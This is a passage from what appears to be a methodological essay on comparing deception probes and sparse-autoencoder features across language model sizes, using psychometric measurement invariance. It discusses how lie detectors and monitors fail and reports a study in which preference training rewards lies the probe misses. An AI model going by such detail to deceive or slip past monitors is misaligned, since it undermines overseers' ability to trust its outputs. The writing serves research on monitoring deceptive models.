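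The high persistence of features in small dictionaries is consistent with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in large ones. A small dictionary contains mostly common features, and Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the features that were active least often were the ones missing from every other seed. Deception is presumably rare in the web text used to train most SAEs, so a deception feature may well be among the less stable ones.

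### One dictionary for several models

Two projects from 2026 use a common dictionary for several models, so feature 500 in one model is feature 500 in all of them. This avoids having to match features between models. But the more the agreement comes from how the dictionary was trained, the less we can learn from it about the models.

In SharedSAE, four models share a dictionary of 32,768 features, but each has its own encoder and decoder. All four process the same text. The method puts their feature values on a common scale, adds them up, and uses the totals to select the same 128 features for every model. Half of the time, it instead bases the selection on one randomly chosen model's values. Training also penalises a model's feature values if they can't reconstruct the other models' activations.

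So training imposes the shared index, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it directly encourages two of their three kinds of agreement. In an earlier version, removing the penalty for failing to reconstruct other models' activations lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70, but hardly affected how well each model's own activations were reconstructed. An SAE could therefore describe each model about equally well without much of the agreement.

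Training a shared SAE doesn't guarantee that it will explain activations nearly as well as separate SAEs. On average, separate SAEs explained 83.1% of the variance in activations, and the shared one explained 80.3% when features were selected separately for each model. This comparison resembles the nested tests in factor analysis. The small loss suggests that most of what these four models represent fits a common description.

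As with the CFI, though, the overall fit can be good even when one item fits badly. The explained variance is an average over all tokens, so a deception feature that worked differently in every model would barely change it.

Other checks give mixed support. When the 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four, and the median correlation was 0.79. Descriptions written separately for each model agreed for 88 of 90 features, but this is unsurprising because training had made those features active on the same text. A feature's effect on a model's output is a better test, because training did not compare these effects. Ognev and colleagues strengthened 280 features in each model and listed the 30 words or word fragments that each feature promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. Features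 with the same index therefore have related but far from identical effects.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translate each model's activations into a common space and then train a single SAE there. On the same text, two models had roughly 24 of their 32 active features in common, an overlap of about 0.6, compared with 0.001 by chance. OLMo-2-7B, which was added after the SAE was trained, did as well as the four original models.

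Here the agreement comes mostly from the translation. Training pulls the models' representations of the same text together, and it also places a new model's representations close to the average of the existing ones. Like the fitted maps described earlier, this could erase a real difference between the models. Kim and colleagues also kept only candidate models that a simple linear map could already align well. They later succeeded in adding ten more models, from 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, to the common space. That is encouraging evidence that activations can be translated across sizes, but they tested the translation by whether the same text could be found again in another model and by using the directions of nine properties, such as refusal. They did not test it on SAE features.

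### Recurring features that do nothing

A feature can recur in every setting tested and still not do what its name suggests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. They searched in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese, and kept features that were often active where a translation begins and shifted the model's activations in a consistent direction. By coincidence, the two models each had 22 features that passed in all four settings.

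Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero and measured the quality of the translations on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. A feature that starts translation should make the translations better when doubled and worse when set to zero. In each model, only one of the 22 features clearly did both.

| Feature | Change when doubled | Change when removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
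| Gemma 2, layer 10, number 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −0.5 to −5.9 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, number 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −3.3 to −4.2 |

The Gemma 2 feature improved translation in all 23 language combinations later tested, and the Gemma 3 feature improved it in 22 of them.

The features recurred across languages within a model. No training imposed this recurrence, but the shared index is not itself a finding, because each model had one fixed SAE throughout. Nobody matched the 22 features of one model with those of the other. The two effective features are still an interesting candidate for a match across models. They come from different layers of models that differ in size and generation. Their effect on behaviour connects them, and this connection doesn't depend on a fitted map or a correlation cut-off.

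The other 21 features might still be good indicators, since a feature can signal that a translation is about to start without causing it. But recurrence alone can't distinguish such a feature from one that responds to the layout of the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that finding a feature again in another training run doesn't confirm its meaning.

### Has anyone matched a deception feature?

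Apparently not. A brief search turned up no feature for deception or harm that anyone had matched between two sizes of a model.

Each study of deception with SAEs has used a single model size. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained lie detectors on the SAE features of Gemma 2 27B, which did about as well as, or slightly worse than, detectors trained on ordinary activations. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) trained SAEs on true and deceptive statements in DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. The two studies used different texts and different parts of the network, so their features can't be matched.

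Feature 7393 in SharedSAE is the closest to a shared harm feature. Ognev and colleagues found it by searching for features that respond to moral wrongdoing and to distress, and it works in all four of their models. However, it is most active on words like "terrible" and "harsh" in passages about war, cancer and exploding munitions, and they label it "general negative affect". A monitor that used it to detect harmful intent would therefore flag harmless text about these subjects, such as a history book.

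Kim and colleagues tested refusal and toxicity across models using probes in their common space rather than SAE features. The toxicity probe had an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model. However, the toxic examples were online comments and the harmless ones were news articles, so the probe may have learned to tell comments from news articles.

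## Can readings be compared when invariance fails or cannot be tested?

Even established questionnaires often fail tests of invariance, and psychologists disagree about how much this matters. Much of the debate is about international surveys of values, where researchers compare dozens of countries and scalar invariance rarely holds.

### Is the requirement overstated?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that non-invariance is an overstated problem. Answers on a closed scale have little room to vary near its ends, so items can correlate differently in two countries just because the averages differ, even if everyone understands the questions alike. They also argue that non-invariance doesn't affect how an index relates to other variables. They would therefore judge an index by those relationships.

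The arithmetic applies to a judge model that grades responses from 0 to 10, and to a probe whose score a researcher has converted into a probability. A rise in the raw score from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but a rise from 3 to 5 lifts it only from 0.95 to 0.99. If the large model's scores are higher overall, its loading will look smaller on the probability scale. Analysing raw scores avoids this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, make a similar point about questionnaires, for which factor models designed for ordered categories already exist. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, reply with a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. Raw probe scores are not on a closed scale, so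 the proof gives no reason to dismiss a failed test on them.

The premise about outside relationships matters more here, because probe researchers usually validate a probe by how well it predicts labels. Suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.6 with lying in both a small and a large model. Adding 0.8 to all the large model's scores leaves the correlation at 0.6 but makes that model look more deceptive. Meuleman and colleagues object that validation by outside relationships already assumes comparable scores. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) share some of Welzel's doubts about relying on a single statistical tool, but they titled their commentary *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. Correlating averages across many models doesn't solve the problem either. If lying rates and intercepts both rise with model size, average scores could correlate almost perfectly with lying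 rates and still exaggerate every difference between models.

Meuleman and colleagues also dispute the idea that a values index is defined by its parts, as a price index is, rather than reflecting an underlying trait. The parts of an index defined this way don't need to correlate. A benchmark that averages rates of lying, omission and flattery could be such an index, but a probe score could not, because deception isn't made up of probe scores.

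One can go further and deny that valid comparisons require invariance at all. On this view, a latent variable doesn't exist apart from its indicators, so there is no true difference for a biased item to distort. Researchers can compare averages over a fixed set of items, much as a drug trial reports an average effect even though the drug helps some patients more than others. Removing the items that behave differently would change what the test measures. Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* offers some practical support from the European Social Survey. For social and political trust in 39 countries, simple averages of the items were almost indistinguishable from the scores of a factor model that allowed approximate invariance. But both methods use the same answers, so a bias in all the items would affect both.

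This argument is persuasive for a school exam, where the syllabus determines the questions, but less so for deception detectors, which have no syllabus. Suppose five detectors, each with a loading of 1 in both models, score the large model higher by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.3. The average difference is 0.5, or 0.3 without the fifth detector. If only the fifth detects misleading omissions, and the large model makes more of them, leaving it out hides real deception. If it instead reacts to long answers, and the large model writes longer ones, keeping it exaggerates the difference. The five differences don't show which explanation is right, but a researcher could lengthen honest answers without changing their content and check whether the fifth detector's score rises.

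### Partial invariance and alignment

Partial invariance, which Byrne and colleagues proposed in 1989, would allow the fifth detector in the example to have a different intercept in each model. The difference in deceptiveness, estimated from the other four detectors, would then be 0.3. This assumes that the researcher has freed the intercept of the right detector and that the other four work the same way in both models.

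In principle, one sound anchor is enough to compare the two models. If the judge has the same intercept and a loading of 1.2 in both, and its average grade is 0.6 higher for the large model, then the large model is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 more deceptive. A second anchor can check the first only if it would fail for different reasons, so two probes trained on the same pair of instructions cannot check each other. A few anchors are enough when there are reasons from outside the data to trust them.

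Freeing parameters by hand becomes impractical with many groups. The 31 models in *Did you lie?* would give 465 pairs to compare for each detector. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, describe an automatic method called alignment. It starts from the configural model, in which the latent variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group. For any other average α and variance ψ, the formulas

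λ = λ₀/√ψ and τ = τ₀ − αλ₀/√ψ

give new loadings and intercepts that fit the data exactly as well as the original ones, λ₀ and τ₀. Since fit can't decide between them, alignment picks the averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible. It adds up roughly the square root of every gap between groups and minimises the total. The square root makes one large gap cheaper than several medium ones. In the example, a difference in deceptiveness of 0.3 gives a total of 1.6 and a difference of 0.5 gives 2.7, so alignment chooses 0.3.

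The method thus assumes that most parameters are nearly equal and a few are very different. Like purification, it can classify biased detectors as sound when most detectors share the same bias, as Muthén and Asparouhov warn. Their rough rule is that results may be trustworthy if up to 25% of the parameters differ, and they recommend a simulation if more do. Five detectors have ten loadings and intercepts in total, so the share is 20% if both parameters are biased in one detector and 40% if both are biased in two.

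### Equal measurement and equal prediction

Even if a detector has the same error rates in two models, its flags can be right much more often in one of them. Suppose it flags 80% of lies and 5% of honest responses in both, and each model writes 1,000 responses.

| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lies | 200 | 20 |
| Lies flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Honest responses flagged | 40 | 49 |
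| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 25% |

In psychology, a test has prediction invariance when people with the same score have the same expected outcome, whichever group they belong to. Roger Millsap showed that when groups differ on the construct, a test can't normally have both prediction invariance and measurement invariance. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) describes the exceptions as "esoteric".

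A developer could raise the detector's threshold for the large model until 80% of its flags were right. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would then catch only about a third of that model's lies.

Borsboom and colleagues also show that measurement invariance generally doesn't produce equal error rates, a result that Heesen and Romeijn (2022) later corrected and generalised in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*. An error rate is an average over levels of the construct, so it depends on how common each level is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of blatant lies and 50% of mild ones in both models. If 80% of the small model's lies are blatant and 20% of the large model's are, the probe catches 82% of the small model's lies and 58% of the large model's. A lower detection rate in one model therefore doesn't prove that the probe works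 differently there.

Single scores have a similar problem. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, considers two people from different groups who have the same total score. If scalar invariance holds and the test is equally reliable in both groups, the expected difference between them on the construct is

κ(1 − ω)

where κ is the difference between the group averages and ω is the share of the score's variance that comes from the construct. Suppose the large model is one standard deviation less deceptive on average. With ω = 0.8, one of its responses is on average 0.2 standard deviations less deceptive than a response from the small model with the same score. For a noisier probe with ω = 0.5, the difference is 0.5. High scores from a mostly honest model are more often due to noise.

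Measurement and prediction can suggest biases in opposite directions. American college admission tests tend to overpredict the grades of ethnic minority students, which suggests a bias in their favour. But *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019), which used data from 176 colleges and universities, found that Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the SAT mathematics test than White students with the same standing on the latent variable.

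Borsboom and colleagues prefer to define an unbiased test by measurement invariance, which is also the right standard for comparing how deceptive two models are. But someone deciding which flags to investigate first needs to know how often a flag is correct, and should estimate this separately for each model.

### What each comparison needs

| Use | Condition | What can replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
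| Ranking responses within one model | None between models | Not needed |
| Comparing how the score relates to something else | Metric invariance | Effects expressed as a share of the gap between labelled lies and honest responses |
| Comparing shares flagged at one threshold | Strict invariance | Error rates measured separately on each model |
| Claiming that the larger model is less deceptive | Scalar invariance, and evidence that the probe measures deception | Lying rates in the same situations, from labels or corrected flag rates |

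A reviewer who reads the 100 highest-scoring responses from one model needs only a probe that ranks that model's responses well. A high AUROC on labelled responses of the same kind is good evidence that the probe does this.

Comparing the effect of pressure on two models' scores requires equal loadings. In the earlier example of the halved scores, pressure raised the average score by 0.6 in the small model and 0.3 in the large one. Labelled lies scored 3 points above honest responses in the small model and 1.5 points above them in the large one, so both increases were 20% of the gap. Dividing by the gap to correct for unequal loadings assumes that typical lies are equally deceptive in both models. Even with equal loadings, the wording of the pressure prompts might raise the score without making the responses more deceptive. A researcher could check this by comparing honest responses written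 with and without pressure.

Comparing flag rates requires stricter invariance because a flag is a yes/no result. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance isn't enough to compare groups on yes/no items. *The mismeasure of culture* argues that invariance standards grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals and rarely suit comparisons between groups. This objection has less force here because an alarm threshold is used to make decisions about individual responses.

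Strict invariance isn't necessary if a researcher measures the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on each model. The lying rate is then

(flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the table of 1,000 responses, the detector flags 20% of the small model's responses and 6.5% of the large one's. The formula gives lying rates of (0.20 − 0.05)/0.75 = 20% for the small model and (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75 = 2% for the large one, which match the true rates. The raw flag rates differ by a factor of only about three, although the lying rates differ by a factor of ten.

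The correction can be imprecise when lies are rare. If the researcher measured the false positive rate on 1,000 honest responses, its 95% interval would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The large model's estimated lying rate could then be from 0.2% to 3.7%, even if the researcher knew the other two rates exactly. An 82% detection rate measured mostly on blatant lies would also be wrong for a model that mostly tells mild ones.

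To claim that a larger model is less deceptive, a researcher needs all this and a fair choice of situations, because two models can rank differently under pressure and in ordinary conversation. Getting the same ranking repeatedly isn't enough, because the same bias can affect every test. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 language models. The models' order was broadly stable across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But in 129 of the 141 questions where a simple word-based check could identify the answer that raised the score, that answer was the second option. A model that tends to pick the second option could therefore score higher in every condition. Similarly, a probe with a higher intercept in the large model could rank that model as more deceptive in every test.

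### Comparing sizes by error rate

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing raw scores. The FAR.AI study tests a way of using lie detectors in preference learning, where a model learns from judgments about which of two responses is better. A linear probe on the original model scores an honest and a deceptive response to each prompt. If the probe flags the lie, a simulated careful labeller prefers the honest response about 88% of the time. If it misses the lie, a simulated cheap labeller prefers the lie about 73% of the time. The researchers then train the model on these preferences.

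They trained a separate probe for each model and set its threshold to catch a chosen share of the labelled lies, from 60% to 99%, so differences in the scores' zero point and unit don't matter. They also kept the amount of change during training about equal, using a standard measure of how far the model's outputs move. The prompt contains the facts the model might lie about, so even a small model has the truth available.

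With thresholds that caught 99% of the labelled lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the 1B Llama model to 14% in the 405B model. The trend was statistically robust in both the Llama and Qwen families at detection rates of 80% or more, but noisier at lower rates.

Equal detection rates on the labelled data didn't carry over to the responses that the trained models wrote. If undetected lies make up 34% of a model's responses, the probe must miss at least 34% of its lies, and more if some responses are honest. The corresponding minimum for the 405B model is 14%, and both minimums are far above the 1% missed in the labelled data. This is understandable, because the cheap labeller's preferences reward the lies that the probe misses. The result is good evidence that the procedure leaves fewer undetected lies in larger models. It doesn't show that larger models are more honest without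 the procedure, or that the probe measures deception the same way at every size.

Setting probes to the same detection rate also does not equalize their false positive rates. At a detection rate of 90%, probes trained on the same kind of data as the test flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama 70B and 1.9% from Qwen 32B. For probes trained on other datasets, Hollinsworth and colleagues report false positive rates of 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. If 10% of responses were lies, 97% of flagged responses would be lies at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with only 13% at a rate of 67%.

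### What a comparison should report

Anyone who publishes a comparison of models by probe scores should state:

- The claim that the comparison supports, such as a difference in lying rates or only in how well the probe works.
- What stayed the same between the models and what the researchers refitted, including the layer, the tokens, the training data and any rescaling.
- Who wrote the responses, how the researchers labelled them, and the estimated share of wrong labels for each model.
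- The true and false positive rates on each model, with their uncertainty, and the responses used to set the threshold.
- The anchors, the reasons for trusting them, and the result with a different choice.
- The results for each kind of text, and the difference between two probes trained separately on the same model.
- How large a shift in the intercept would overturn the conclusion.

The last item is easy to calculate and often informative. If the large model's average score is 0.3 standard deviations lower than the small model's, an unnoticed shift of 0.3 standard deviations could explain the whole difference. If the spread of scores stayed the same, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would be needed to raise the frozen Mistral probe's false positive rate from 1% to 15%.
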